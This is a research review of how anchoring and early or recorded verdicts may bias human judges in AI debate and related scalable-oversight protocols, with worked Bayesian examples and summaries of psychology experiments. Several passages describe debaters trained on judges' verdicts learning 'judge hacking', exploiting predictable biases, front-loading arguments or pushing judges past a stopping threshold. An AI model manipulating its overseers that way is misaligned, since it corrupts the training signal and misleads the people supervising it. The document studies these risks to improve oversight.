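# Anchoring and Commitment Effects on Human Judges in AI Debate and Oversight

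## Debate, consultancy and critique, and the ways an early verdict could matter

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge decides which answer to believe. The judge receives the arguments one after another and may well make up her mind before the last one. Anchoring and commitment effects could then lead her to give later arguments too little weight because of an early impression or verdict.

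The need for debate comes from how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, training yields models that merely sound truthful. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael asks how anyone can supervise a system on a task they can't perform themselves. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes a scalable oversight protocol as one that uses a weaker judge's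 supervision to produce a training signal for a highly capable AI.

### One question under each protocol

In an invented example that follows the set-up of Michael and colleagues, the debaters can read a short story that the judge cannot. A ship's captain in the story turns back halfway to port, and the judge must decide whether he did so because the fuel was running out (answer A) or because he had caught his navigator lying about their position (answer B). The right answer is B.

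In **debate**, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Under Michael and colleagues' rules, the judge reads the question and both answers, then enters a probability for each before seeing any arguments, say 50% and 50%. The debaters then write their opening statements without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations that the software marks as verbatim. Debater A quotes the captain cursing at the fuel gauge, and debater B quotes a quarrel with the navigator. The judge reads both statements, enters a new probability (70% for A) and can add questions or comments, all of which the debaters see. She can then stop, making 70% her final answer, or continue for another round and lose a little of her score. Suppose she continues for two more rounds. In round two, the debaters argue over whether the quarrel came before or after the ship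 turned. In round three, debater B quotes a line that puts the tank at half full, with the port a day away.

Other debate experiments handle the judge's answer differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had judges choose an answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before the debate and again afterwards. They did not pass the first answer on to the debaters. They collected it because a judge who ends up right may have been right from the start, in which case the debate deserves no credit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did not ask for an early answer. Their participants read six turns in a fixed order and could give a verdict only after marking every turn as read.

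In **consultancy**, one expert argues for a single assigned answer, usually chosen at random so that it is correct half the time. The judge sees both answers but reads the case for only one, which she has to probe with her own questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that each round had as much text as a round of debate. If the consultant is assigned answer A, nobody has any reason to mention the half-full tank unless the judge asks how much fuel was left. An early leaning could therefore mislead her by keeping her from thinking to ask such questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a lone and possibly dishonest adviser, and it mostly serves as a baseline for debate. In **open consultancy**, which Kenton and colleagues also study, the expert argues for the answer it prefers. This is closer to what happens when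 someone asks a chatbot a question and then argues with the reply.

In **critique-assisted evaluation**, a person rates an AI's output with the help of written criticism of it. For example, an AI writes a paragraph explaining that the captain was short of fuel, and a critic, perhaps the same model with different instructions, writes that the tank was half full. The person reads both and rates the paragraph. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order of solution, critique and verdict, but with an AI judge. The definition doesn't specify when the person commits to a rating, so a designer can ask for one before the critique and another after it, or for a single rating at the end. Either way, the person usually sees the AI's answer before the objections to it.

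### What may have happened before round three

The line about the tank is the best evidence for B, and it comes last. By then, several things could have happened that lead the judge to give it too little weight, and experimenters can easily confuse them with one another.

One is an outside **anchor**, a value, claim or framing that someone else supplies and that pulls later judgments towards it. For example, the screen might have shown "an earlier model gave A 80%" above the question, or the first speaker might have opened with "this is a story about a ship running dry". The judge has not decided anything yet, but she may start from 80% and adjust too little, or read every later quotation as a detail in a story about fuel. Liu and colleagues define anchoring as a pull towards information that comes first, even if it is irrelevant, which covers both cases. They add that in legal cases an early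 hypothesis may continue to dominate after further evidence should have changed the assessment.

Even without an anchor, a judge may find debater A more convincing after round one and write nothing down. This private **leaning** can cause predecisional distortion, which means reading new evidence as more favourable to the leading side than it really is. A judge who leans towards A can see half a tank as a worrying amount of fuel. She may also stop too early. Michael and colleagues score the judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability she finally gives to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Under that rule, a judge who is 70% sure has a good deal to gain from hearing more, but one who is 99.5% sure expects to lose by continuing, even if the next round were certain to settle the question. If she became that sure too soon, she would stop before hearing about the tank.

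A **recorded verdict** is an answer or probability that the judge enters before seeing all the arguments. Recording "A, 70%" might affect her later judgment beyond the effect of already leaning toward A. The number can work much like an anchor from which she adjusts. She may also have looked for reasons to justify it, which will then come to mind in later rounds, or she may want to be consistent. A **commitment effect** is the change in how a judge uses later evidence that is caused by having chosen or recorded a verdict. Recording a verdict could in principle make her easier to persuade, because writing 70% might remind her that she had real doubts.

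The last possibility is that **other people can see the verdict**. In Michael and colleagues' debates, both debaters see the judge's probability change from round to round. She would have to reverse herself in front of them, and she may not want to look careless. But the debaters also change their behaviour. Debater B learns that the judge is worried about fuel and looks for the line about the tank. Debater A learns that the judge is at 70% for A's answer and may decide to say as little as possible. If the final verdict differs from the one she would have reached in private, the difference may be due entirely to these changes in what the debaters say.

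Debaters can see a verdict only if the judge has recorded it, and a judge who records a verdict normally already leans that way. So an experiment that compares judges who report a probability every round with judges who answer once at the end changes more than one thing. To isolate the effect of recording, an experimenter would need two groups of judges who have heard the same arguments and lean the same way, and would ask only one group to write its answer down. To isolate the effect of visibility, the experimenter would ask both groups to write their answers down but show the debaters only one group's answers. Ideally, the debaters would argue from a fixed script. The effect of an anchor is easier to isolate because the experimenter can supply the anchor before the judge has any opinion.

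The distinction also matters for design, because a developer can easily delete an early answer box or hide its contents from the debaters, but nobody can stop a judge from having a hunch after round one.

### What a predictable error is worth to a debater

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI, so a judge who undervalues round three could affect the agents' training as well as get some questions wrong. Their paper, *AI safety via debate*, describes a zero-sum game in which each agent maximises its probability of winning, and the judge's verdict determines who wins. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to the model that wrote the solution, that model receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

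Training on such rewards strengthens whatever the winning side did. Suppose judges who lean towards A after round one reliably discount what they hear in round three. A debater that opens with its most striking material will win more often than one that builds a careful case, and training will favour that strategy even if nothing in the system represents the judge's psychology. Carro and colleagues call it *judge hacking* when AI systems exploit judges' biases. Random mistakes are much less of a problem, since they favour neither side and tend to cancel out over many debates. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, also distinguishes noise, which more sampling can overcome, from systematic error, which remains. According to the post, trained debaters influence which questions reach the human, so they may steer towards the ones that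 people get wrong. A low error rate on everyday questions therefore wouldn't show that judges will be reliable in these debates.

An honest debater can also put its strongest arguments first, so a bias towards early material does not automatically favour lies. But the bias does work against refutations in particular, since a refutation has to come after the lie it refutes. This matters because Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

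The error could also spread beyond one judge. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to decide most debates. If the model were trained on verdicts from judges who cling to their first answers, its predictions would presumably reproduce that error.

### The worry in 2018 and 2019

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, illustrated their debate proposal with an example in which the judge has to change her mind twice. Two agents argue about where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali seems better because it is warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which favours Bali again. Irving and colleagues specify that the debate does not stop when the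 human thinks they can judge correctly, because the human may be confident and wrong after each statement. It ends when an agent resigns because it no longer believes that another statement could change the human's mind.

Among their reasons to worry, they listed *belief bias*, the tendency to evaluate arguments by prior beliefs rather than by logical validity. They did not know whether an agent could successfully respond if its opponent opened with a falsehood that the human already believed. They offered possible remedies, such as taking a majority vote among several judges or training people to judge better. They also worried about the opposite failure. If each new statement still swings the human to the other side at the end of a debate, the method isn't working, and they proposed to check for this by asking the human's opinion after different statements. But this check requires interim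 verdicts, and if giving a verdict makes people hold on to it, debates will appear to settle partly because of the check itself.

A year later, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argued that machine learning researchers could not settle such matters alone. Language models could not yet hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They described a judge with too much confirmation bias, who readily accepts misleading evidence and then rejects the arguments showing why it is misleading. Debaters facing a fixed judge would learn either to help that judge or to exploit her weaknesses. They guessed, calling it only an intuition, that debate corrects people's errors when their judging ability is above some threshold and amplifies those errors when it is below.

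They also had a practical reason for letting debaters know what the judge is thinking. In one informal debate about computer science, the honest debater lost because the lay judge had misunderstood the question and the debater never found out. The researchers let a judge ask questions in the next debate. Hiding an early verdict from the debaters as a precaution could bring that problem back.

### When a judge hardly moves

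It remains unsettled whether people who form or record a verdict early discount what they hear later, how large the discount is, and whether a protocol can avoid it. How far judges move may not answer these questions, even though a judge who says 70% for A after round one and 65% at the end seems to have held on to her early verdict.

The judge may not have anchored on her early verdict. The later rounds may have only repeated the opening in other words, or debater B may never have found the line about the tank. Debater A may also have answered it well, by quoting a passage that reveals half the fuel is seawater. In a debate that works as Irving and colleagues hoped, further argument should eventually stop changing the judge's mind, so small movements near the end are expected. A judge who swings from 70% to 20% on the final speech could be correcting herself or overweighting the last thing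 she read.

Researchers can interpret the size of the change only by comparing it with the change that the later arguments warranted. They can estimate the warranted change by calculation, if the strength of the evidence is known, or by giving the same arguments to other judges who have not committed to an early verdict.

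## What an early verdict should do in theory

Anyone who can put a number on the strength of each argument can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a judge ought to move. The calculation is easiest in log odds, where it is only addition. For a judge choosing between answers A and B after three rounds of evidence $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$,

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2,E_3)}{P(B\mid E_1,E_2,E_3)}=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log\frac{P(E_k\mid A)}{P(E_k\mid B)}$$

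The first term on the right is her prior, meaning what she believed before the debate. Each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable that round's evidence would be if A were right than if B were. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and one bit doubles the odds.

### The captain's debate in numbers

Suppose the judge of the captain's story starts at 50% for A, so her prior log odds are zero. In round one, the captain's cursing at the fuel gauge favours A by 3 to 1 (+1.58 bits). In round two, debater B shows that the quarrel came before the ship turned, which favours B by 2 to 1 (−1 bit). In round three, the half-full tank favours B by 4 to 1 (−2 bits). The judge's probability for A rises to 75%, falls to 60%, and ends at 27% (−1.42 bits), so she picks B.

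If the tank had come first and the fuel gauge last, her estimate would have moved to 20%, then 11%, and still ended at 27%. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) calls this property informational path independence. People depart from it when they give more weight to earlier information (a primacy effect) or to later information (a recency effect). The sum also has no term for the act of typing "75%" after round one. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) point out in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* that a request for an interim judgment gives the judge no new information about the problem, so it should not affect her final judgment.

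In a real debate, the terms add up this simply only if the rounds are independent once the answer is fixed. Otherwise each likelihood ratio has to account for what the judge has already heard, so a quotation that debater A merely repeats in round three adds zero bits. Order can also be informative, for instance if debater B produces the line about the tank only after two rounds of evasion. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) describes a Bayesian model of people answering two questions, in which order effects appear because the respondent believes beforehand that the questions are correlated. So an order effect by itself doesn't prove that a judge has broken Bayes' rule.

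A commitment effect would violate a slightly different requirement, which the economist Sarnoff calls prior sufficiency. Under this requirement, the same signal should have the same effect on anyone who currently holds the same belief. If two judges are both at 75%, hearing about the tank should move them equally far, even if only one has written her estimate down.

### Three errors with the same result

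Suppose that recording a verdict after round one halves the judge's sensitivity to everything that follows. Her log odds become

$$1.58+\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(-2)=0.08$$

which is about 51% for A. She has moved a long way from 75%, and would probably describe herself as open-minded, but she still picks the wrong answer.

The 51% judge goes wrong because her sensitivity to evidence changes partway through. Caution alone would not have caused her error, since a judge who gives half weight to all three rounds, including the first, ends at 38% and picks B. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* shows this more generally with a weighted version of Bayes' rule. People who overweight or underweight all new evidence by the same factor reach the same final belief whatever the order, but underweighting one's previous belief produces recency.

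At least two other errors would also take her to 51%. She might weigh rounds two and three correctly but give A a fixed bonus for being her chosen answer, in this case 1.5 bits. Or she might discount only what opposes her verdict, giving it half weight, and take agreeing evidence at full strength. With $L_1$ for her log odds at the verdict and $\ell_k$ for the log likelihood ratio of round $k$, the three accounts are

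$$\text{reduced gain: } L=L_1+g\,(\ell_2+\ell_3)$$

$$\text{fixed bonus: } L=L_1+b+\ell_2+\ell_3$$

$$\text{selective discounting: } L=L_1+w_2\ell_2+w_3\ell_3$$

where $g$ is ½, $b$ is 1.5 bits, and each $w$ is ½ for evidence against the verdict and 1 for evidence in its favour.

Nobody could use the captain's debate to tell these judges apart, because both later rounds oppose the verdict. An experimenter has to give them later evidence that agrees with the verdict. Suppose the judge records 75% for A and then hears one more round that favours A by 4 to 1.

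| Judge | Final belief in A, original debate | Final belief in A, one later round favouring A by 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 27% | 92% |
| Reduced gain | 51% | 86% |
| Fixed bonus | 51% | 97% |
| Selective discounting | 51% | 92% |

The reduced-gain judge is now less confident in her answer than she should be, which isn't what most people mean by stubbornness. The judge with a bonus is too confident. The selective judge is exactly as confident as she should be, and her error appears only when the evidence turns against her answer.

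The accounts also have different consequences in a long, evenly matched debate. Suppose each side makes ten points after the verdict, each worth 2 to 1. The points cancel out, so a Bayesian judge stays at 75%, as does a judge with reduced gain. The judge with a bonus stays at 89%. But the selective judge moves half a bit toward A with every pair of points and ends at 99%. If judges discount selectively, a debater who is ahead after round one benefits from any exchange of equally good points and has a reason to prolong it.

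In practice, a single final percentage would not show whether a judge had added a fixed bonus to the chosen side or given agreeing evidence too much weight, since the two would look much alike. Varying the strength of the agreeing evidence would help separate them. A bonus adds the same number of bits whether the later round is worth 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, but extra weight adds more to the stronger round. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, used this kind of test on judgments of moving dots. Their simulations confirmed that a fixed shift towards the chosen side cannot make people more sensitive to agreeing evidence than to opposing evidence, yet their participants were. Participants also gave agreeing evidence more weight than evidence seen before the choice, so the selective account may need to include a boost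 for agreeing evidence as well as a discount for opposing evidence. Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, had earlier favoured a general loss of sensitivity to later evidence over a shift. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* reports the same general loss in a second kind of task, and this loss can coexist with selective weighting.

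Some judges will look committed to an early verdict even though giving it did not affect them. Talluri and colleagues tested one such possibility, in which slowly changing noise affects both the first choice and the later estimate. Similarly, a debate judge who likes debater A's manner would pick A early and overrate A's later speeches for the same reason. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, the judge starts with several priors because she is unsure which to trust, and she keeps only some of them after each piece of evidence. Her first selection carries forward, which produces primacy and never recency, even if nobody asks her for a verdict.

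### A model that predicts the opposite

The best-known psychological theory of order effects gives little support to the idea that recording verdicts entrenches them. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published their belief-adjustment model, in which people start from an anchor, their current belief, and adjust it as evidence arrives. In the notation used here, the core formula, which *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* credits to them, is

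$$P_k=P_{k-1}+w_k\,[s(x_k)-R]$$

Here $P_{k-1}$ is the belief before the new item, $s(x_k)$ is the item's strength, positive or negative, $R$ is the reference point the person compares it with, and $w_k$ is the weight of the adjustment. In the simplest version, $R$ is zero. In a later variant, $R$ is the minimum strength the person will accept, so a weak argument for A can lower belief in A.

The weight depends on the current belief. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect: the more strongly people believe something, the more negative information lowers their belief and the less positive information raises it. The simplest weights with that property are

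$$w_k=\alpha P_{k-1}\ \text{for negative items},\qquad w_k=\beta(1-P_{k-1})\ \text{for positive items}$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the person's sensitivity to each kind. A negative item then removes a fixed share of whatever belief is there, and a positive item closes a fixed share of the distance to certainty.

This is enough to produce recency. If each round of the captain's debate is just strong enough to move a judge at 50% as far as Bayes' rule would, round one closes half the distance to certainty in A and moves the judge from 50% to 75%. Round two removes a third of her belief in A, returning her to 50%, and round three removes three fifths of it, leaving her at 20%. She is then more convinced of B than the Bayesian judge, who ends at 27%. If the rounds are reversed, she ends at 57% for A, because the fuel gauge evidence now comes last. The reduced-gain judge ended at 51% with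 the original order, so the two theories predict errors in opposite directions.

With one positive and one negative item, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by the product of the two shares, so strong, conflicting evidence should give the largest recency effects. When all the items point the same way, the shares multiply to the same result in any order, so there is no recency effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) lists this among the model's predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects with conflicting evidence. They were larger when the items were further apart in value, and some remained even after training meant to help people understand the task.

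A medical example shows how well the arithmetic can work. In an experiment described by Trueblood and Busemeyer (2012) in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, 315 physicians estimated the chance that a patient had an infection, starting from an average of 67%. Those who saw the history and physical examination first rose to 78%, then fell to 51% after the laboratory results. Those who saw the laboratory results first fell to 44%, then rose to 59% after the history and examination. The laboratory results removed 35% of the existing belief in one order and 34% in the other, almost exactly the constant share that the formula requires. The history and examination fit less closely, closing 33% of the distance to certainty when they came first and 27% when they came second. Multiplying the average shares gives an expected difference of about ten points between the orders, and the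 actual difference was eight. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and Trueblood and Busemeyer prefer a different model, which fitted data from a similar jury task better than two earlier models did.

How people respond matters too. In step-by-step responding they give a new judgment after every item, and the formula applies each time. In end-of-sequence responding they give one judgment after everything. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* describes the corresponding process as one adjustment of the initial anchor in the light of the whole series, or

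$$P_n=P_0+w\,[s(x_1,\dots,x_n)-R]$$

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, summarise Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. When a task is short and simple, step-by-step responding should produce recency and end-of-sequence responding should produce primacy, so an answer box after every round would counter first impressions. When a task is complex, meaning that it involves a large amount of information or unfamiliar material, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency either way, because combining many items at the end is hard and people fall back on updating as they go. An AI debate over a hidden text surely counts as complex, so their model implies that the last speaker has the advantage under both ways of responding and the choice between them shouldn't matter much.

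Qiao and Lagnado's own test supports only part of this. They gave 159 people four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence in a criminal case. Among those who judged after every item, the average final probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who judged only after each complete set showed no order effect, although the model predicts one for a task this complex. In a second study, people judged the first set item by item and the second set as a whole. Order again made no reliable difference, so recording four judgments on the first side's evidence had not tied people to that side.

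The step-by-step group also estimated how likely each item would be if the defendant were guilty and if he were innocent. Their guilt ratings stayed close to what Bayes' rule would give from these estimates and their previous ratings, but they still failed the yardstick because the order of the items affected the outcome. Presumably the order changed how strong the items seemed, or small errors built up over the eight steps.

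### When each answer slows the next change

Yearsley and Pothos start from a theory that makes recording harmful. They borrow the mathematics of quantum mechanics, without any claim about physics in the brain. A person's opinion is an arrow that can point along an axis for "innocent", along one for "guilty", or anywhere between. Evidence rotates the arrow. Asking for a verdict forces it onto one of the axes, with a probability equal to the squared cosine of the angle to that axis, and so throws away any partial movement. If the evidence as a whole would rotate the arrow by an angle $\gamma$, and the person gives $N$ equally spaced verdicts including the last, the chance that she says "innocent" every time is

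$$\cos^{2N}\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{N}\right)$$

If the evidence is strong enough to turn the arrow all the way from innocent to guilty, the chance of staying at "innocent" is zero with one verdict at the end, 25% with two verdicts, 53% with four, and 81% with twelve. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect.

A more realistic version of the quantum model allows for mistaken answers and for evidence of unequal strength. In a test of this version, 450 people read about a suspected poisoning, and nearly all first judged the suspect innocent. They then read twelve weak items of prosecution evidence, and some groups gave extra verdicts along the way. If interim verdicts have no effect, people can't be more likely to say "innocent" at every check than to say it at the last check alone. In the data, the chance of saying "innocent" at every check generally rose with more checks, then dipped at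 the highest numbers, where mistaken answers pile up. The quantum model beat a matched Bayesian model by a factor of about 340,000.

That is good evidence against the simple Bayesian model and weaker evidence for the quantum one, since other theories in which answering changes the person answering might explain the result equally well. The participants also had to justify each verdict in writing, so the effect may come from having argued for innocence.

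The conflict with Hogarth and Einhorn may come partly from what people were asked to record. Yearsley and Pothos asked for guilty or innocent, so people could not answer "innocent, but less sure than before". Qiao and Lagnado collected a probability alongside each verdict. If a forced choice discards the accumulated doubt, a debate judge who enters 75% should be safer than one who ticks A. This is a guess, and the quantum approach does not guarantee it. In *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*, Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2019) had people rate a probability, watch more evidence and then rate it again. Their quantum model predicted that the first rating would interfere with the second, while the rival classical model predicted no interference.

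### The evidence a judge never hears

All these theories assume that the judge is still listening in round three. But a judge who can end the debate early may miss the tank even if she is unbiased. If she stops after round one with a well-calibrated 75%, she will be right three times in four, and further rounds would take more time.

The scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used deducts 0.05 for each extra round, so we can calculate when a judge should stop. Suppose she expects the next round to favour one side by 4 to 1, and to point to the right answer four times in five. If she is 75% sure of her answer, hearing that round raises her expected score by 0.21, well above the 0.05 penalty. If she considers only the next round, she should continue until she is about 96% sure.

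Now suppose her verdict has halved her sensitivity, so she expects the same round to shift the odds by only 2 to 1. Once she is 81% sure, the round no longer seems worth hearing. An opening that favours A by 5 to 1 takes her to 83%, so she ends the debate there, with a one in six chance of being wrong. A judge with normal sensitivity would have gone on. Reduced sensitivity therefore both weakens the effect of later evidence and makes that evidence look too weak to wait for. A debater who knows this can concentrate on getting her past the threshold in the first speech.

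Early stopping also makes the other errors harder to measure. If a judge stops after round one, we can't observe how she would have treated round three. The judges who go on are mostly those who were unsure, and they may well be the easiest to sway. Carro and colleagues avoided this by fixing their debates at three turns per debater. A fixed length shows every judge the late evidence, though it can't make a judge who has already decided read it closely.

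## Laboratory experiments on choosing before all the evidence is in

Bronfman and colleagues tested whether making a choice changes how people use later evidence. Participants watched eight two-digit numbers, shown at two per second, before an interruption. On some trials they then had to choose whether the average so far was above or below 50, and on others they only had to press the space bar. The instruction appeared after the eighth number, so participants had no reason to watch the first half differently on trials that required a choice. After the interruption they watched eight more numbers, then estimated the average of all sixteen by sliding a bar along a ruler from 0 to 100.

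### What the choice did to the second half

All sixteen numbers count equally towards the average, so both halves deserve the same weight. Researchers from Bronfman's team and Talluri's later re-analysed the data in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, with a model that in outline is

$$\text{estimate}=w_1X_1+w_2X_2+\text{noise}$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the averages of the two halves as the participant perceived them, measured from 50. Suppose the first half averages 46 and the second 60, so the right answer is 53. Someone who weights the halves 40:60 will say 54.4, and someone who weights them 60:40 will say 51.6. (These weights are invented.)

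The model also accounts for misperception. A participant who says "above 50" about numbers that average 48 has probably misjudged them upwards, and her final estimate will be too high for that reason alone. On trials with a choice, the model therefore allows only perceptions that agree with her answer. Without this restriction, the estimated effect of choosing would include errors made before the choice.

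Participants gave more weight to the second half of the numbers than the first when they had only pressed a key in between, but more to the first half when they had made a choice. The change was statistically reliable across the 20 participants in the analysis (p = 0.01). The two weights had about the same total in both cases, so choosing seems to have moved weight from the later numbers to the earlier ones.

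A simpler check supported the same conclusion. When participants had made a choice, it was harder to tell from their final estimates alone whether the second half had been high or low (p = 0.0004). A fixed shift towards the chosen side would not have this effect, since it would move the estimates after high and low second halves equally.

It is less clear how much harm this did. Bronfman and colleagues reported that choosing made people's estimates of the average worse, but in the re-analysis, estimates followed the true average about as closely with a choice as without one. The second result makes sense because people who had made no choice were already giving the late numbers too much weight, so giving the early numbers too much weight instead needn't make estimates less accurate. A commitment effect could even help a judge who would otherwise give the last speech too much weight.

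In Bronfman and colleagues' second experiment, which used simple visual evidence, making a choice made people less likely to revise their decision. The re-analysis added a visual task from Talluri and colleagues' 2018 study. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for three quarters of a second, then either reported whether it drifted clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line or pressed a neutral button. After watching a second cloud, they estimated the average direction of both. The weighting flipped here too (p = 0.03). Only ten people took part, although each did about a thousand trials of each kind.

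In both tasks, more evidence always followed a neutral key press, but a choice often ended the trial at once with feedback, half the time in the dot task and two thirds of the time in the number task. This is a flaw because participants could have learned that the trial was probably over once they chose, and so paid less attention to any later evidence. The re-analysis acknowledges this and proposes repeating the experiments without the feedback trials. Until someone does, the loss of sensitivity might be due entirely to expecting the trial to end rather than to commitment. A debate judge could have the same expectation after entering a verdict, but fixing and announcing the number of rounds should remove it.

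The researchers also recorded pupil size in the dot task, because pupils widen when the brain's arousal systems are active. Pupils widened more after a choice than after a neutral button press, and on trials with a choice, the people whose pupils widened most gave the second cloud the least weight. One possible explanation is that a burst of arousal pushes the brain's decision circuits into a settled state that new evidence does not easily change. But the extra widening caused by choosing did not predict the extra loss of sensitivity caused by choosing, which would have been the most important evidence for this explanation. With only ten participants, the study leaves this explanation speculative.

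### Whether agreeing evidence loses weight too

Talluri and colleagues had already used the dot task to test which later evidence people underweight. They recruited sixteen people and kept ten, after two dropped out and four gave estimates that hardly followed the motion. Participants gave extra weight to a second cloud that agreed with their choice, and gave a disagreeing one less weight than the first cloud. Bronfman and colleagues' number data showed the same difference between agreeing and disagreeing evidence.

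The extra weight on agreeing evidence can be consistent with a general loss of sensitivity, because the two findings have different baselines. Researchers measured the general loss by comparing sensitivity to the second half of the evidence after a choice and after a key press. Talluri and colleagues compared the second cloud with the first, using only trials that included a choice. Late evidence gets extra weight in these tasks even when nobody chooses, so agreeing evidence may have kept the weight it would have had without a choice, while opposing evidence lost most of its weight. This would also explain why people with a larger general loss tended to have a larger bias towards agreeing evidence (a correlation of 0.59 across the two tasks). Comparing the weight of agreeing evidence after a choice with its weight after a key press would test this explanation.

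A second difficulty with the selective finding is that Talluri and colleagues left out the trials without a choice, so they could not separate the act of choosing from the opinion behind it. They did show that the bias followed people's answers more closely than it followed the first cloud's actual direction, which rules out the first cloud itself as the main cause. But someone who wrongly answers "clockwise" usually also has the impression that the dots moved clockwise, and that impression might have been enough to bias her even if she had not pressed a button.

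### Her own answer or somebody else's

In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) compared judgements people made themselves with judgements given to them. Thirty participants watched twelve small discs appear one after another and estimated the centre of the distribution that the discs came from. After the sixth disc, they either judged whether the centre lay left or right of a line or saw a cue that gave the correct side 75% of the time. They pressed a button in both cases.

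After either a choice or a cue, the next discs had more influence on the final estimate if they fell on the same side as that choice or cue. This bias was stronger after people's own choices, even though the choices were right less often than the cues (59% versus 67% on the trials used for this comparison, where the centre was close to the line). So an outside anchor can produce the same kind of distortion as a verdict, but a weaker one. The comparison can't show that the act of answering made the bias stronger, because a person's own choice, unlike a cue, also reflects what she already believed.

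The bias lasted for only two discs, though, and the last four had about the same influence whichever side they fell on. Final estimates leaned towards the chosen or cued side in both conditions.

Park and colleagues also recorded magnetic signals from the participants' brains. They found no sign that the parietal cortex, a region involved in locating things, registered the unwelcome discs less precisely, but its activity for those discs matched the final estimate less closely. They concluded that people take in contrary evidence and then fail to use it, and suggested that incentives or training might therefore correct the bias. They didn't test either remedy, and in the choice condition the statistical support for equally precise registration was weak.

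A choice can also distort how people remember evidence they have already seen. Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, had people judge which category a tilted pattern belonged to and then estimate its tilt. The estimates were more consistent with the category judgments than noisy memory alone would explain. They propose that people treat their category judgment as correct when they estimate the tilt. This fits the extra weight on first halves in the number task. If the same happens in a debate, a judge who enters "A" after round one might remember that round as better for A than it was, and B would then need a stronger round three to change the judge's mind.

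### When people know they will have to choose

A participant who only has to estimate an average doesn't need to take a side until the experimenter asks her to, but a debate judge knows from the start that she has to pick A or B and will probably lean one way whether or not anyone asks. Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, studied decisions in which people know they will have to choose. One of their experiments tested directly whether interim questions cause the bias or only reveal it.

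Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical options, such as two urns with different chances of winning and losing money. They learned about each pair in five steps. The first fact strongly favoured one option and the fourth strongly favoured the other, and the researchers swapped these two at random. After each fact, participants rated which option it favoured, named the option that was leading and said how confident they were that they would end up choosing it.

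The first experiment, with 515 students, established the bias. A control group rated the same facts without deciding, and each fact they saw concerned a different pair of options, so they could not develop a favourite. People who were choosing rated later facts as more favourable to the option that had started ahead than the control group did, by 0.41 points on a nine-point scale. They chose an option 65% of the time when its strong fact came first and 38% when that fact came fourth. Distorted reading of the later facts accounted for part of this gap. The bias was about as large for medical and political decisions as for gambles.

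The experiment on interim questions used only gambles. Of 223 students, 116 answered the questions after every fact. The other 107 looked at each fact for at least five seconds and answered nothing until the final choice. The order of the facts mattered somewhat less in the group that answered the questions, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). If the questions had created the bias, order should have mattered more in that group. When a gamble's strong fact came first rather than fourth, the odds of choosing that gamble were 1.63 times as high with the questions and 2.64 times as high without them. Miller and colleagues point to two earlier experiments, on winter coats and beach resorts, in which leaving out the questions also had no significant effect on final choices.

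This null result could simply reflect too small a sample. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published figures, suggests that the questions could have done anything from reducing the order effect (measured as an odds ratio) by two thirds to increasing it by about 16%. A large entrenching effect is therefore unlikely in this task, but a substantial benefit is still possible. A benefit would fit Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction that answering step by step weakens first impressions in short, simple tasks.

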